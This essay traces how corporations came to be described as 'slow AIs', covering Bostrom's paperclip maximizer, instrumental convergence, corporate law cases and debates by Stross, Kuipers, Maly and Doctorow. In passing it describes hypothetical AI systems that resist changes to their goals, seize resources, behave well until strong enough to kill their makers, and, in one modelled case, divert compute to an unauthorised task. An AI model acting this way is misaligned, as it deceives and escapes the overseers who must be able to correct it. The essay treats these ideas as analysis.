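# Corporations as "slow AIs": where the description came from and how it spread

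## What does it mean to call a corporation a slow AI?

In a speech in December 2017, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross referred to "the very old, very slow AIs we call corporations". He published the text as *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018). The phrase describes a corporation as an artificial system that pursues a goal, much as some researchers fear a machine might, but acts more slowly than software because it runs on people, paperwork and law. Writers have used the phrase both to warn about what goal-driven machines will do and to criticize what firms already do. The idea draws on the theory of dangerous AI and on company law, and readers need some knowledge of both to understand it.

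### Terms from the theory of AI

The standard example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagined well-meaning programmers who mistakenly give a powerful machine the sole goal of making paperclips. The machine resists every attempt to change that goal and turns first the Earth and then stretches of space into paperclip factories. It does this without malice toward people, who are simply not part of its goal. Such a machine is now called a paperclip maximizer.

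Bostrom's machine can do all this because it is a superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. The definition doesn't specify what a superintelligence is made of, so it could be a computer or cultured brain tissue, for example. Bostrom thought the last step to superintelligence might take days, since an AI could repeatedly improve its own code, using each improvement to make the next. Others call this rapid self-improvement an intelligence explosion, or "foom" in forum slang.

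"Optimizer" is a broader word and assumes less. It covers any process, conscious or not, that steers the world towards outcomes that score high on some measure. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom offered "optimization process" as a neutral name for a system that might contain nothing like human beliefs or desires. The word also suits firms, because it lets people ask what a company steers towards without first settling whether a company can want anything.

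The 2012 paper also sets out the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means. Bostrom listed five: survival, protection of the goal itself, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Even a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would have reason to gather computing power without limit and to remove anyone who might interfere. He added, in a qualification that matters for companies, that an agent competing with others of similar strength may lose more than it gains by grabbing more resources.

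A system is misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers intended, or from those of the people it affects. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models a case of the first kind, in which AI agents inside a firm divert computing power from the work its owners wanted done to an unauthorised task. A factory that profits from polluting a river may be doing what its owners intended, and be misaligned only with the people downstream. Stross and his successors mostly mean this second kind when they compare firms with AIs. On the forums of around 2010, the usual term for a powerful AI whose goals leave out human welfare was unfriendly AI, or UFAI.

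### What the law makes of a corporation

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a single actor. US Chief Justice John Marshall gave the classic description in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819): "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs Meta and many other large American companies, this means in practice that a corporation can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, appoint officers to act for it, and set up other corporations.

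A corporation's members are replaceable. Marshall explained that the law treats a succession of many people as the same body, so the property need not change hands whenever a trustee dies. Stross compared employees to the cells of an animal. The Delaware statute also grants a corporation "perpetual succession", meaning that it can exist indefinitely, unless its founding document sets a limit. Few companies last indefinitely, though. Stross said the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500 share index had fallen from 60 years in the 1950s to under 20 by the time he spoke.

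Profit is the least clear-cut of the features. Marshall's artificial being was a college, a charity with no owners to enrich, so the corporate form does not by itself imply a profit goal. For business corporations, the Delaware judge Travis Laster stated the strong view in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024) that directors must in good faith seek to maximize the value of their own firm for its stockholders. A Meta shareholder had argued that sensible investors diversify, and that directors should therefore weigh the harm their decisions do to the economy as a whole. Laster dismissed the claim but described the problem behind it. A factory that saves money with a dirtier process raises its profits, and its owners keep the whole gain but may feel very little of the pollution. The return that directors pursue for stockholders is usually called "shareholder value".

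Other lawyers describe a weaker duty. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the US Supreme Court that the law does not make companies pursue profit "at the expense of everything else". Owners may agree to spend more on clean production than regulations require. By then, over half of the American states had also created a special type of company for owners who want both profit and a public benefit. The legal scholars Johnson and Millon, quoted in Leo Strine's *Corporate Power Is Corporate Purpose II*, hold that every business must make a profit to survive but that the law gives it broad discretion to moderate its pursuit of profit.

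The comparison has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker one, a firm needs profit only to survive, so it resembles an agent that has some other final goal and needs money as a means. Stross mostly argued for this version, saying that companies may exist to brew beer or sell insurance, but those that bring in no revenue go bust or get taken over by a competitor. The stronger version calls a firm a maximizer in Bostrom's sense, which requires more than needing profit to survive. It fits the duty that Laster described better than it fits how many actual companies behave.

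### A biscuit company as an AI

Pellow Foods does not exist. Suppose that it makes oat biscuits, employs 900 people and has shares on a stock exchange.

An AI program's goal is in its code or training, while Pellow's is in the directors' duty to stockholders, a target for earnings per share, and the bonuses that depend on that target. The purchasing manager may care mainly about other things, but as long as her bonus goes up when ingredients get cheaper, they will tend to get cheaper. Saying that Pellow "wants" cheaper ingredients is shorthand, as people who use the comparison generally know. The education researcher Punya Mishra, in *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers*, concedes that such language treats companies as if they were conscious, but defends it by arguing that nobody has better words for systems this complicated.

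Pellow gets information from supermarket tills, customer surveys and audited accounts, much as software gets it from sensors or a stream of data. These sources pick up things that involve money, but no one at Pellow counts the fish below its wastewater pipe. Even measuring a harm does not ensure that a company will act on it, as the complaint against Meta illustrates. Laster noted that Meta's managers treat engagement, the amount of use people make of its platforms, as a key metric because more engagement means more advertisements seen. The complaint alleges that the company altered Facebook's algorithm after engagement fell, that staff memos then recorded that the change had made content on the site angrier, and that Mark Zuckerberg refused corrections that would have reduced engagement. The case never reached a trial on those allegations, but if they are right, the company knew about the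 harm and still put engagement first.

Pellow's memory consists of its recipes, its supplier files and a checklist that a shift supervisor wrote in 2009 after a customer found a metal fragment in a packet. The supervisor has retired, but the night shift still follows the checklist, though some of them could not say why. *From Firms to Computation* (2025), a paper on AI and the evolution of institutions, treats such routines as a firm's genes, which store what the organisation knows and change under selection. These routines make staff replaceable, since a newcomer can take one over without knowing its history.

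Pellow acts through people who have authority to bind it. When the purchasing manager signs a contract for cheaper palm oil, Pellow owes the money, even if she resigns the next morning. Alito remarked in the Hobby Lobby case that corporations, apart from the human beings who own, run and work for them, "cannot do anything at all". That is true of every step Pellow takes, but calling Pellow a slow AI adds the point that the steps can produce a result no one person chose. The purchasing manager wanted a lower price, the engineers wanted a recipe that would run on the old ovens, and the new recipe happens to put more grease into the river.

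To help the company survive, Pellow's directors keep a cash reserve, buy insurance and pay a trade association to argue against stricter rules on wastewater. If a rival tries to buy up the shares against their wishes, they may resist, within limits that Laster traced through two Delaware cases of the 1980s. When the oil company Unocal faced a hostile bid at $54 a share, its board offered the other stockholders debt with a face value of $72 a share if the bidder gained control, and the state's Supreme Court let the defence stand. Eight months later, in a case about the cosmetics company Revlon, the same court held that once directors have decided to sell, their job is to get the best price and no longer to preserve the company. Delaware law thus treats a company's survival as a means to the stockholders' return. This is very close to what Bostrom meant by calling survival instrumental, except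 that a court can tell the directors when to stop defending the company.

Bostrom's list also includes protecting the goal from change, and the Dartmouth case is a good example. New Hampshire had passed a law that enlarged the college's board of trustees to 21, let the state's executive appoint the new members, and put a board of 25 overseers above the trustees. The old trustees went to court to keep the charter as the founders had written it, and they won.

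The last part is speed. Suppose a company's customers begin to prefer a rival's cheaper biscuits on 5 January. The tills record the change that day, and a pricing program with the same data could cut the price within hours. At the company, an analyst sees a dip in the weekly report and blames the weather. The quarter ends on 31 March, the accountants finish the figures in mid-April, and the board asks for options at its meeting at the end of the month. In June it picks a cheaper recipe. The old oil contract runs until August, so the new biscuit reaches the shops in September. The company has taken eight months to respond, and it spent most of that time waiting for a report or a meeting.

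This is what "slow" means in "slow AI", and hiring more people does not fix it. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI risk, points out that no number of people working together will program an operating system in one minute. A larger staff lets a company do more things at once, such as sell coffee in thousands of places, but each decision still takes as long as people need to read, meet and agree. If Pellow bought the pricing program, parts of the company would run at the speed of software, but the choice of what the program should maximize would still go to the board in April with everything else. Companies are slow only compared with software. Mishra complains that they move too fast for the governments that try to regulate them.

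### An old idea and a newer phrase

People who say "the idea is old" may mean different things. The idea that a corporation is a non-human agent does not depend on computers. Marshall expressed it in an 1819 court opinion, where he wrote that a succession of individuals could act "like one immortal being". Nothing in the opinion suggests that he found this being sinister.

The comparison with AI in particular is the narrower claim that a corporation is the kind of agent AI theorists worry about, one that pursues a measure by whatever means work, including means that its makers did not foresee and other people would not accept. Authors can make or reject this claim without calling anything slow. Mishra built his version around paperclips. Bostrom raised the likeness in 2003 only to deny that corporations are superintelligences, because he considered them too loosely integrated to count as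 intellects.

The phrase "slow AI" appears in Boing Boing's *llcs are slow ais* (2017), a post about Stross's speech. In the post, the novelist and blogger Cory Doctorow attributed the view to Stross, the writer Ted Chiang and himself. This is good evidence that Doctorow thought the three of them agreed, but no evidence that all three had used the phrase. It has since been applied to more than companies. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, uses "slow-AIs" for markets and state bureaucracies, most of which have no shareholders and some of which have hardly any legal existence.

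## Who compared corporations with artificial minds before 2014?

Some early versions of the idea compared companies with living things and left AI out. In the undated essay *The New Organisms*, Tim Tyler proposed companies as promising candidates for humanity's immediate descendants. In his analogy, a company's business logic is its genome, which new branches copy with variations. Companies also trade pieces of it, eat one another and die. Workers are the cells, but they are unreliable because they can quit and they fight over mates. Tyler noted that ants solved this problem with sterile workers, and he expected governments to control their companies by similar means, until a company served the state much as an organ serves a body. Stross came closer to AI in his novel *Accelerando* (2005), but its predatory financial intelligences belong to an imagined future. The comparison with existing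 organisations began on blogs in the last weeks of 2010.

### A singularity in the past

The statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote in a short blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (28 November 2010), that the singularity had already happened. Futurists use the word for a moment when machines become smarter than people and the future stops being predictable. Shalizi meant the industrial revolution, which he considered over by the end of 1918. He listed the usual signs of a singularity and said that each had already appeared. His equivalent of the artificial minds futurists expected was markets and bureaucracies, public or private. He called them "vast, inhuman distributed systems of information-processing, communication and control" and wrote that they had an "implacable drive" to expand.

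He chose the word "drive" because "agenda" and "purpose" seemed too human for networks that "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", although they never stop calculating. He also called the whole idea a "semi-crank pet notion". Most of the writers who followed him hedged less.

The science-fiction editor Patrick Nielsen Hayden (2010) reposted the piece in full in *Awaiting the owl* on 5 December, and Stross commented there the next morning. He pointed out that the novelist Vernor Vinge had originally used "the singularity" to mean the arrival of an AI as able as a human that could keep upgrading itself. Stross thought the world needed such an AI "like we need a hole in the head", and that it needed specialised tools that do what people tell them instead.

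Four days later he published his own post about corporations. He had almost certainly read Shalizi by then, but his opening comments under the repost deal with the First World War and AI and don't mention companies, so they don't show that he got the idea from Shalizi. Shalizi's connection to a later writer, Brad DeLong, is easier to show, because Shalizi kept a list of blogs that had linked to him and DeLong's is on it. The "slow-AIs" that DeLong wrote about in 2025 are largely Shalizi's markets and bureaucracies under a new name.

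### Stross's alien invasion

Stross's post of 10 December 2010, "Invaders from Mars", starts from the common complaint that voting changes nothing and the politicians always win. The left-wing writer Peter Frase (2010), in *Marx's Theory of Alien Nation*, summarised Stross's explanation as a loss of power in two stages. First the law recognised corporations as persons, and then corporations captured the democratic process through corruption and bribery, both open and subtle.

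Stross described the corporation as a hive organism whose workers join and leave, and put its goals ahead of their own while they belong to it. Its three goals are growth, profitability and the avoidance of pain, by which he meant lawsuits, prosecutions and falls in shareholder value. He put the average life expectancy of corporations at about 30 years but thought them potentially immortal. He wrote that they live in the present, with little regard for the past or the distant future, and generally show a "sociopathic lack of empathy". In his account, politicians and chief executives who go along with them can live well, but anyone who resists is crushed. He concluded that the world now exists "for the benefit of non-human entities with non-human goals", and that people live "in the aftermath of an alien invasion".

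Stross's invaders are aliens, and his argument doesn't depend on AI. He was explaining why voters feel powerless and drew no lesson about machines. But his account of pain is easy to restate in AI terms. In those terms, a lawsuit or a fine lowers the organism's score, and the organism can protect its score just as well by getting the law changed as by behaving better.

Frase suggested a machine version of the metaphor on the same day. He liked the post but thought its real target was capitalism. In Marx's account, money is used to buy goods that are then turned into more money, with no natural stopping point, and the capitalist is only the person who carries this out. Capitalists don't need to be bribed to serve capital, because they have come to see its needs as their own. Since people made these aliens themselves, Frase wrote, the proper science-fiction allegory would be a robot takeover,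 as in the *Matrix* or *Terminator* films.

The economist Paul Krugman disagreed with Stross in a more basic way. *Aliens among us* (2010), on the science-fiction site Futurismic, quoted his reply three days after Stross's post. In the financial crisis, Krugman saw "avaricious individuals exploiting corporate forms to enrich themselves", often wrecking the corporation as they did so. He named Lehman, AIG and Anglo-Irish. One commenter on the site called the corporation a "cardboard scapegoat", because talk of its will lets bankers say that the bank made them do it. The commenter preferred to compare a corporation with a car, which nobody sends to prison when a drunk driver crashes it.

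Krugman's examples do count against the idea that a corporation is a hive organism, since an organism that puts its own survival ahead of its members shouldn't let a few of them destroy it by looting. His examples are less relevant to cases where a company does harm that none of its staff intended. Another commenter on Futurismic thought both men were right, because corporate structure gets most employees to go along and also gives the kleptocrats a protected place to work from. That seems the best reading of the crisis, and it means that much of the blame lies with corporate structure.

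### The unfriendly AI on LessWrong

A member of LessWrong, the forum on reasoning and AI risk that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, called corporations AIs outright in *The UFAI among us*. One commenter quoted Stross's passage about the alien invasion, so the discussion under the post was running after December 2010. Another still called Yudkowsky's institute SIAI, a name it had given up by 2013, which suggests that the comment was written before then.

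The author suggested building an AI with people as its components, because people are already fairly smart and a wholly artificial intelligence is hard to build. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace that splits work into small tasks for humans, was a simple example. The author asked whether such an AI would be less frightening, or less likely to develop goals of its own, and then pointed out that most people probably already belong to one, a corporation. The author didn't think corporations were very good AIs, because information travels down the hierarchy well but up it badly, and they are even worse at combining many small hints from their staff. These weaknesses reminded the author of AI from the 1970s.

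Despite the title, the author thought that corporations had come to value much the same things as people do, including loyalty, alliances, status, independence and power, even though their bodies and needs are different. They had even gone through similar stages of social development, with stockholders in place of voters and contract law in place of criminal law. From this the author inferred that human values don't depend on human hardware or on accidents of history, and that any mind of roughly that intelligence would develop them if it had to compete. The ethics of corporations might therefore be a good guide to the values that other AIs will start out with.

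The author argued against the simpler explanation that corporations have human-like values because humans run them. Suppose that Joe works for Apple. He thinks it more ethical to give money to Amnesty International than to Apple, and he also wants more money for himself. If Joe were putting his own values into the company, Apple would give its money to Amnesty and to Joe. Instead, Apple pursues money for Apple. The company has Joe's wish for "more money for me", but "me" now means the company, and Joe had no reason to bring that about.

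But Joe doesn't set Apple's goal. As one commenter replied, money for Apple means money for its shareholders, who are humans and want it. Another added that if the humans who built the corporation had wanted cheese, it would pursue cheese. A third mentioned people who see executive pay as evidence that insiders do subvert companies in the way the author thought they didn't, which is close to Krugman's point.

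Commenters also criticised the list of shared values. One observed that almost all large organisations show the "basic AI drives", an early version of instrumental convergence that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had set out in 2007. The same commenter said that alliances, status, power and resources are means, not basic human values. If people and companies both want resources, that may show only that resources are useful. Someone else listed human traits that companies seem to lack. Companies rarely get bored, they don't give each other money without expecting a return, and they merge, which people who value their individuality probably wouldn't do even if they could. The author conceded that altruism and merging were "very good points". This leaves little support for the claim that competition produces human values, rather than just a desire for useful things.

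Later in the text, the author wrote that even if corporations had developed values like those of humans, we should expect them to treat humans the way humans treat cattle.

A different objection was that corporations "cannot FOOM", meaning that they can't improve themselves explosively as a programmed AI might, so other companies, governments and customers keep them in check. One reply was that monopolies have come closest to explosive self-improvement and tend to be among the least friendly corporations. Another commenter argued that a modern corporation sent back to the 1950s, with only the technology of that time, would easily outcompete its rivals because of its modern methods. The commenter thought the same would be true of any fifty-year gap since the Middle Ages, and that ten years is a fast improvement cycle for a corporation.

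The thought experiment is evidence that companies in general get better over the decades, but not that any one company could set off an intelligence explosion by itself. Most of the time-travelling corporation's methods would have come from business schools, consultants and rivals. When another LessWrong member raised the same subject in *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a commenter replied that organisations are "highly disanalogous to potential AIs" and face severe diminishing returns.

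Participants also disagreed about whether any of this mattered to the original post. One said that slow improvement didn't prevent people from learning about an AI's values from a corporation's. The reply was that it did, because an agent that can improve itself quickly has reason to work on that first, and so will behave differently from the beginning.

Yudkowsky commented after someone asked whether governments and some religions should also count as UFAIs. He found it amusing that people "of a certain political bent" call corporations superintelligences or UFAIs. He argued that they divert effort from a "vastly underaddressed global catastrophic risk" by reinterpreting the label, and put that effort into "tugging on the same old rope" that millions of others are already pulling. He added that they never think of applying the label to governments and religions, which they are less keen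 to disparage. He later wrote a fuller analysis of the comparison.

The accusation of inconsistency fits some people better than others. "Invaders from Mars" was about corporations alone, but Shalizi had explicitly included public bureaucracies, and a participant in the LessWrong thread was already planning an article called "Religions as UFAI". Another participant defended singling out corporations because they have legal personality. As for diverted effort, Yudkowsky may have been right about the way many people use the comparison, but that doesn't affect whether it is accurate. The complaint was also an odd response to this post, because its author wanted to use corporations to predict what AIs would be like. The idea didn't come only from outsiders, either. The author noted that Michael Vassar, president of Yudkowsky's institute around that time, had raised some of the same points two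 weeks before the post went up, in a talk at the transhumanist conference H+.

Commenters also challenged the label itself. One said that ancient Egypt had covered a desert in useless mausoleums, and asked what "UFAI" (unfriendly AI) could still mean if it applied to any human group. Another asked whether SIAI, a nonprofit corporation, was an unfriendly AI. The author admitted choosing the term "more for emotional impact than out of belief in its accuracy".

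### An AI researcher's definition

In the paper *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, Benjamin Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, argued that a corporation is an intelligent agent in the sense used in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook. The textbook defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. In Kuipers's account, a corporation has goals, makes plans to reach them and spends resources on carrying them out.

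Even a thermostat passes that test, since it has a sensor and something to switch on. Kuipers made a stronger case for calling corporations "intelligent" when he described how a corporation knows things and reasons. Some of its knowledge is in databases, reports and memos, but most is in the minds and skills of its staff, including their sense of how their particular company does things. Some of its reasoning follows set business processes. The rest often begins with one person's decision, which colleagues check against the company's goals and priorities before anyone acts on it.

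Kuipers still had to show that the agent was the company and not the people in charge of it. He didn't claim this for a tiny firm, whose agency he called "effectively indistinguishable" from that of its founders. For a large firm, he gave the example of Apple, which fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. He argued that this could not have happened if Jobs and Apple had been the same agent.

The example shows that Apple wasn't Jobs, but not that it was anything more than the other managers, who had beaten him in an office power struggle. Kuipers anticipated this objection and replied that the struggle was real but was also the mechanism by which the corporation made its decision, much as competing signals between neurons determine what a brain does. Both descriptions can be true. Which is more useful depends on whether different managers, in the same company with the same incentives, would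 have done the same thing, and one firing isn't enough to tell.

Kuipers placed for-profit corporations in a larger "genus" of corporate entities that also includes nonprofits, unions, churches and governments. This answers Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody applies the idea to governments and religions, although Kuipers didn't mention him. Kuipers also insisted that a corporation is not a person. In his view, it probably isn't conscious, so it can't feel shame or guilt, and its only imagination comes from people like Steve Jobs.

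Kuipers thought the risk of intelligent robots taking over the world was "very small", and he worried more about companies. He argued that Darwinian selection gives surviving corporations a drive to stay alive and gather wealth, while a robot is designed by people and may have no such drive. Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence, from the same year, casts doubt on this contrast because it gives a machine a reason to survive without any history of natural selection. By his own reasoning about corporations, then, Kuipers should have been somewhat more worried about robots.

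He thought the danger for humans was subjugation. He wrote that they were no more at risk of extinction than "the chicken or the dairy cow", which recalls the remark about cattle on LessWrong. He also imagined a corporation, perhaps in finance, that had automated away all its workers and even its shareholders. He thought this could plausibly become the aim of any company that sees human work purely as a cost.

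Kuipers nevertheless ended the paper hopefully. He thought corporations could change, because he read the law as leaving directors room to consider people other than shareholders. When everyone acts selfishly, he argued, much of a society's wealth goes into attack and defence, and everyone ends up poorer. Evolution might therefore come to favour corporate entities that follow rules of responsible conduct and enforce them on each other. Because evolution is slow and painful, he hoped that people and corporations could use what they already know to get there sooner. He suggested that a company might draw on its employees' moral sense instead of overriding it for profit, as companies tended to do. He called corporate entities "these AIs" in this part of the paper.

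The weak point is enforcement. Society may do better when every company behaves, but a single company can do better still by cheating while the others behave. The law is the obvious way to stop this, but Kuipers had already warned that corporations are powerful enough to influence the law.

io9 covered Kuipers's paper in *Collectively intelligent artificial creatures are already among us, argues scientist*, which appeared on Gizmodo and compared the paper's abstract to the opening of a Stross novel. The writer accepted Kuipers's authority because he studies AI, "so he knows one when he sees one", but suspected the paper was a "weird Singulatarian rejoinder to the Occupy movement". The suspicion had some basis, since Kuipers discussed Occupy Wall Street and the Tea Party as signs that rights and responsibilities had got out of balance.

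In a thread on the community site MetaFilter on 13 May 2012, a user called blahblahblah, who claimed to study corporations for a living, dismissed the paper as a "political screed" presented as science. The user wrote that corporations are organisations like any other, and that psychology, sociology and economics explain what their members do. The user also argued that anyone who has worked in a corporation knows it is no super-competent Darwinian competitor, that companies tend to get worse at making money as they age, and that the average Fortune 500 company lasts only 40 to 50 years, less than most humans do.

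Another user, verb, defended Kuipers on both counts. Kuipers had written that a corporation's lifespan has no fixed limit, and verb argued that an average lifespan doesn't contradict that. To verb, employees who complain that their company makes no sense from the inside are a bit like cells in a body complaining that human beings make no sense. A third user called the unlimited lifespan a red herring, since corporations can last forever in theory but never do.

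The critics had the stronger argument about lifespan. Kuipers needed corporations to live long because compound interest becomes powerful only after several decades, and a typical large company will be near its end by then. The point about cells is harder to dismiss. A company can be muddled inside and still move in a steady direction, so office experience alone can neither refute nor support the comparison. By this time people were beginning to notice that such comparisons were recurring. A user called Doktor Zed remarked that the idea of corporations as collective entities had begun circulating online only fairly recently, and quoted Stross's alien-invasion comparison as a more whimsical version.

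### Profit gone feral

In 2013 the writer Tim Maly connected the comparison to the literature on dangerous AI. *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, on his blog Quiet Babylon, responded to Ross Andersen's article about human extinction, which Maly had found through the blogger Jason Kottke. Andersen's article describes an AI that humans reward by pressing a button whenever it answers correctly. The machine acts to get as many presses as possible, and it behaves very well until it has enough power to do without its makers. Then it kills them and sets up something that presses the button faster.

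Maly responded that "we already have one of those". He argued that profit-maximising firms have broadly added a lot of value to the world, but that in many important cases their pursuit of profit also harms people, and that they are very good at meeting their own needs. He suggested that profit had perhaps long been close to human benefit without being the same thing. Hardly anyone would notice the difference as long as the best way to make money was to invent products and improve customers' lives. At some point it became possible to reshape the planet instead, and capitalism had "gone feral".

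Maly's comparison fits AI theory more closely than anything in Stross's post or Kuipers's paper. He borrowed a specific mechanism, in which a system pursues a stand-in for what its makers want and looks safe until it grows strong. His title is about corporations, but his post describes the whole profit-seeking economy going feral, which is closer to what Shalizi and Frase had in mind.

Maly's account depends on an earlier period when profit mostly served people, followed by a turn, but he gave no date or example of that turn. He partly acknowledged the problem, calling the post "hastily thrown together" and attaching "about a million caveats" to it, because the histories of racism, sexism and colonialism make it very hard to say how much good the pursuit of profit ever did. If profit-seeking firms were doing grave harm in the 18th century, then the system never went feral, because it had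 always treated people that way when they couldn't resist.

The technology blogger Eugene Wei passed on Maly's argument in *The singularity already happened*, calling it intriguing but raising two doubts. Destroying the environment or the human race would eventually be bad for profits, and most companies don't live as long as an average person, which is probably too short a time to carry out a long-term plan against humanity. Maly's version doesn't really need a plan, though, since a company can do lasting damage in a single quarter if the damage costs it nothing. Unlike most of the others, Wei drew a practical conclusion, that people should perhaps have more respect for antitrust law if short lives are what keeps companies from becoming that dangerous.

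## How did the comparison become a reply to public fears of AI?

A year after Tim Maly's post, newspapers were carrying warnings about AI. In May 2014 The Independent ran *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, in which the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists warned that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. One of the three was Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook that Kuipers had used. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared that summer. Early in 2015 Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for AI that reliably does what people tell it to. Musk had spoken of "a dangerous outcome" from AI research, according to ITPro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"*.

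Shalizi, Stross and Maly had borrowed from science fiction to describe markets and companies. Because of these warnings, by 2015 a writer could also use the comparison to ask where the fear of AI came from. Eugene Wei, who had earlier passed on Maly's argument, quoted the Hawking group's warning in a post called *We should take Skynet seriously*. Skynet is the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. Cory Doctorow thought people already took Skynet seriously but had misidentified it.

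### Doctorow's explanation of the fear

Doctorow's essay *Skynet Ascendant*, in the July 2015 issue of the science-fiction magazine Locus, starts with a theory of science fiction. Writers imagine all sorts of futures, and editors, booksellers and readers make a few of them popular. The popular ones are poor predictions, but they show what people hoped for and feared at the time.

He gave two earlier examples, taking the economic history largely from Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*. After the Second World War, when growth was enriching the middle class and governments were building highways, readers bought stories about cities in space. In the 1980s, governments began to favour investors over workers, and cyberpunk novelists wrote about skilled people as a semi-disposable underclass, with the very rich living above them in orbital hotels.

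In the 2010s many people feared that AI would run out of control. Doctorow thought this fear was "way out of proportion" to what AI could do. He argued that Google's self-driving cars worked only on roads that people had mapped by hand, that the US National Security Agency couldn't name a plot its mass surveillance had stopped, and that personalised advertising was terrible. So he looked for something else that people might be afraid of, and wrote, "I think it's corporations." In his view, people had built "autonomous, transhuman, transnational technologies" whose bodies were spread across the economy, even though nobody had built Skynet. His everyday example was the internet-connected product that locks its owner into expensive refills and disables itself if it detects tampering.

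Doctorow's argument first goes wrong where it compares the fear of AI with AI's performance. Hawking's group had called self-driving cars and the computer that won at *Jeopardy!* "merely symptoms" of an arms race, and expected them to seem minor next to what the coming decades would bring. They compared the situation to receiving a message from a superior alien civilisation saying it would arrive in a few decades. Nobody would judge that threat by what the aliens had done on Earth so far. With his list of failures, Doctorow was therefore answering a claim the scientists hadn't made, and AI has since gone far beyond the systems on his list.

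His theory is more plausible for cinema audiences, who may not have had any forecast in mind. But it doesn't single out corporations. Skynet is a military computer, and Doctorow himself mentioned that the National Security Agency had named a surveillance programme SKYNET, so the fear could just as easily be of the state. The first reader to comment on the essay thought that zombies meant more to people than AI did and might express a fear of the rebellious masses. Doctorow's economic history is mostly about rich people regaining their hold on governments, which is closer to Krugman's "avaricious individuals" than to autonomous corporations.

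He would have needed more evidence to choose between these explanations, such as a finding that people who distrust big companies are also more afraid of AI. The closest thing to that on the page is a comment from another reader, who had been calling corporations "Skynet" for quite a while.

Explaining why a fear is popular also doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. A film about a flood may do well because its audience feels overwhelmed by debt, but a real flood could still happen. Doctorow's guess about why *Terminator* lasted was reasonable, but the popularity of the fear doesn't show that it is really about firms. Ted Chiang later made a similar inference about a narrower group, technology executives.

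### Accounting rules as code, people as gut flora

Doctorow's description of corporations doesn't depend on his diagnosis of the fear. He wrote that they run on a form of code made up of financial regulation and accounting practices. The comparison works because accounts, like a program, take in only certain inputs, and a worker's misery doesn't affect them until it leads to a strike or a resignation.

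Doctorow also called people the "inconvenient gut-flora" of the corporation. Tyler, Stross and Kuipers had compared employees to the cells of a body, whereas gut bacteria are separate creatures that the body depends on but can replace. A person has no feelings about them and takes antibiotics if some of them attack. Doctorow thought that corporations fight their human adversaries in the same way, with "impersonal viciousness". Bostrom's paperclip machine also acts without malice.

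The new image is better than comparing employees to cells, because employees have lives and interests outside the company. But it fits some employees better than others. One reader replied that attracting talented workers is much harder for companies than "eating yogurt".

### Does the law forbid empathy?

Doctorow claimed that the modern version of this code "literally prohibits corporations from treating human beings with empathy". He meant fiduciary duty, the legal duty of people who manage something for others to act in those others' interests. In his account, managers must make a worker or customer miserable if doing so would make an investor richer, unless the misery would end up hurting the investor's quarterly return.

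People usually support a claim like this by citing *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.*, which the law professor Stephen Bainbridge recounts in *Why We Should Keep Teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (2022). By 1916 Henry Ford's company was earning almost $60 million a year. Ford had raised his workers' minimum pay to $5 a day, twice the going rate, and cut the price of a car from $900 to $360. Then he stopped paying special dividends so that he could cut prices further and build an enormous factory. The brothers John and Horace Dodge, who each owned five percent of the shares, sued. They had used their dividends to help start a rival car company.

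Ford testified that he wanted to do "as much good as we can, everywhere, for everybody concerned", and incidentally to make money, though he could have argued that high wages and low prices were good for business. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors may choose how to pursue that end but may not change it. In Bostrom's terms, the court gave the company a fixed final goal.

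The court's ruling was narrower than this language suggests. It made the company pay the dividend but refused to block the factory, because "judges are not business experts". It also accepted that directors could set wages, hours and prices, and could even build a hospital for their workers. Bainbridge thinks that Ford would probably have won if he had made a business case. Mark Roe (2021), in *Dodge v. Ford*, argues that Ford had one: he was sharing a monopoly's profits with his workers to keep them cooperative. If Roe is right, Ford lost because he denied seeking profit, and he denied it because explaining this strategy in court would have damaged the brand with both workers and car buyers.

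The owners of Craigslist, a largely free website for classified advertisements, ran into the same principle in 2010. eBay had bought 28.4% of the company and later begun to compete with it. Jim Buckmaster and Craig Newmark, who owned the rest, adopted a "poison pill", a takeover defence that in this case kept eBay from selling its stake as a single block. They said they wanted to protect the site's public-service culture after their deaths.

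Chancellor William Chandler of the Delaware Court of Chancery found that they had really done it to punish eBay. He also held that an open policy of not maximizing the company's value for its stockholders couldn't justify the pill. He wrote, "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." He cancelled the pill and an issue of new shares, but Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* reports that he upheld a change that made it harder for eBay to elect a director. He didn't order Craigslist to charge for its free listings, and he remarked that the two men could keep the site's culture as it was for as long as they held a majority.

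Chandler could leave the listings alone because of the business judgment rule. Under this rule, courts presume that directors acted in good faith and won't overturn a decision that has any rational business purpose. Chandler mentioned charitable gifts and higher salaries as choices that a court wouldn't question. Bainbridge believes the rule would protect even the directors of a cigarette company who stopped all advertising, knowing they would sell fewer cigarettes.

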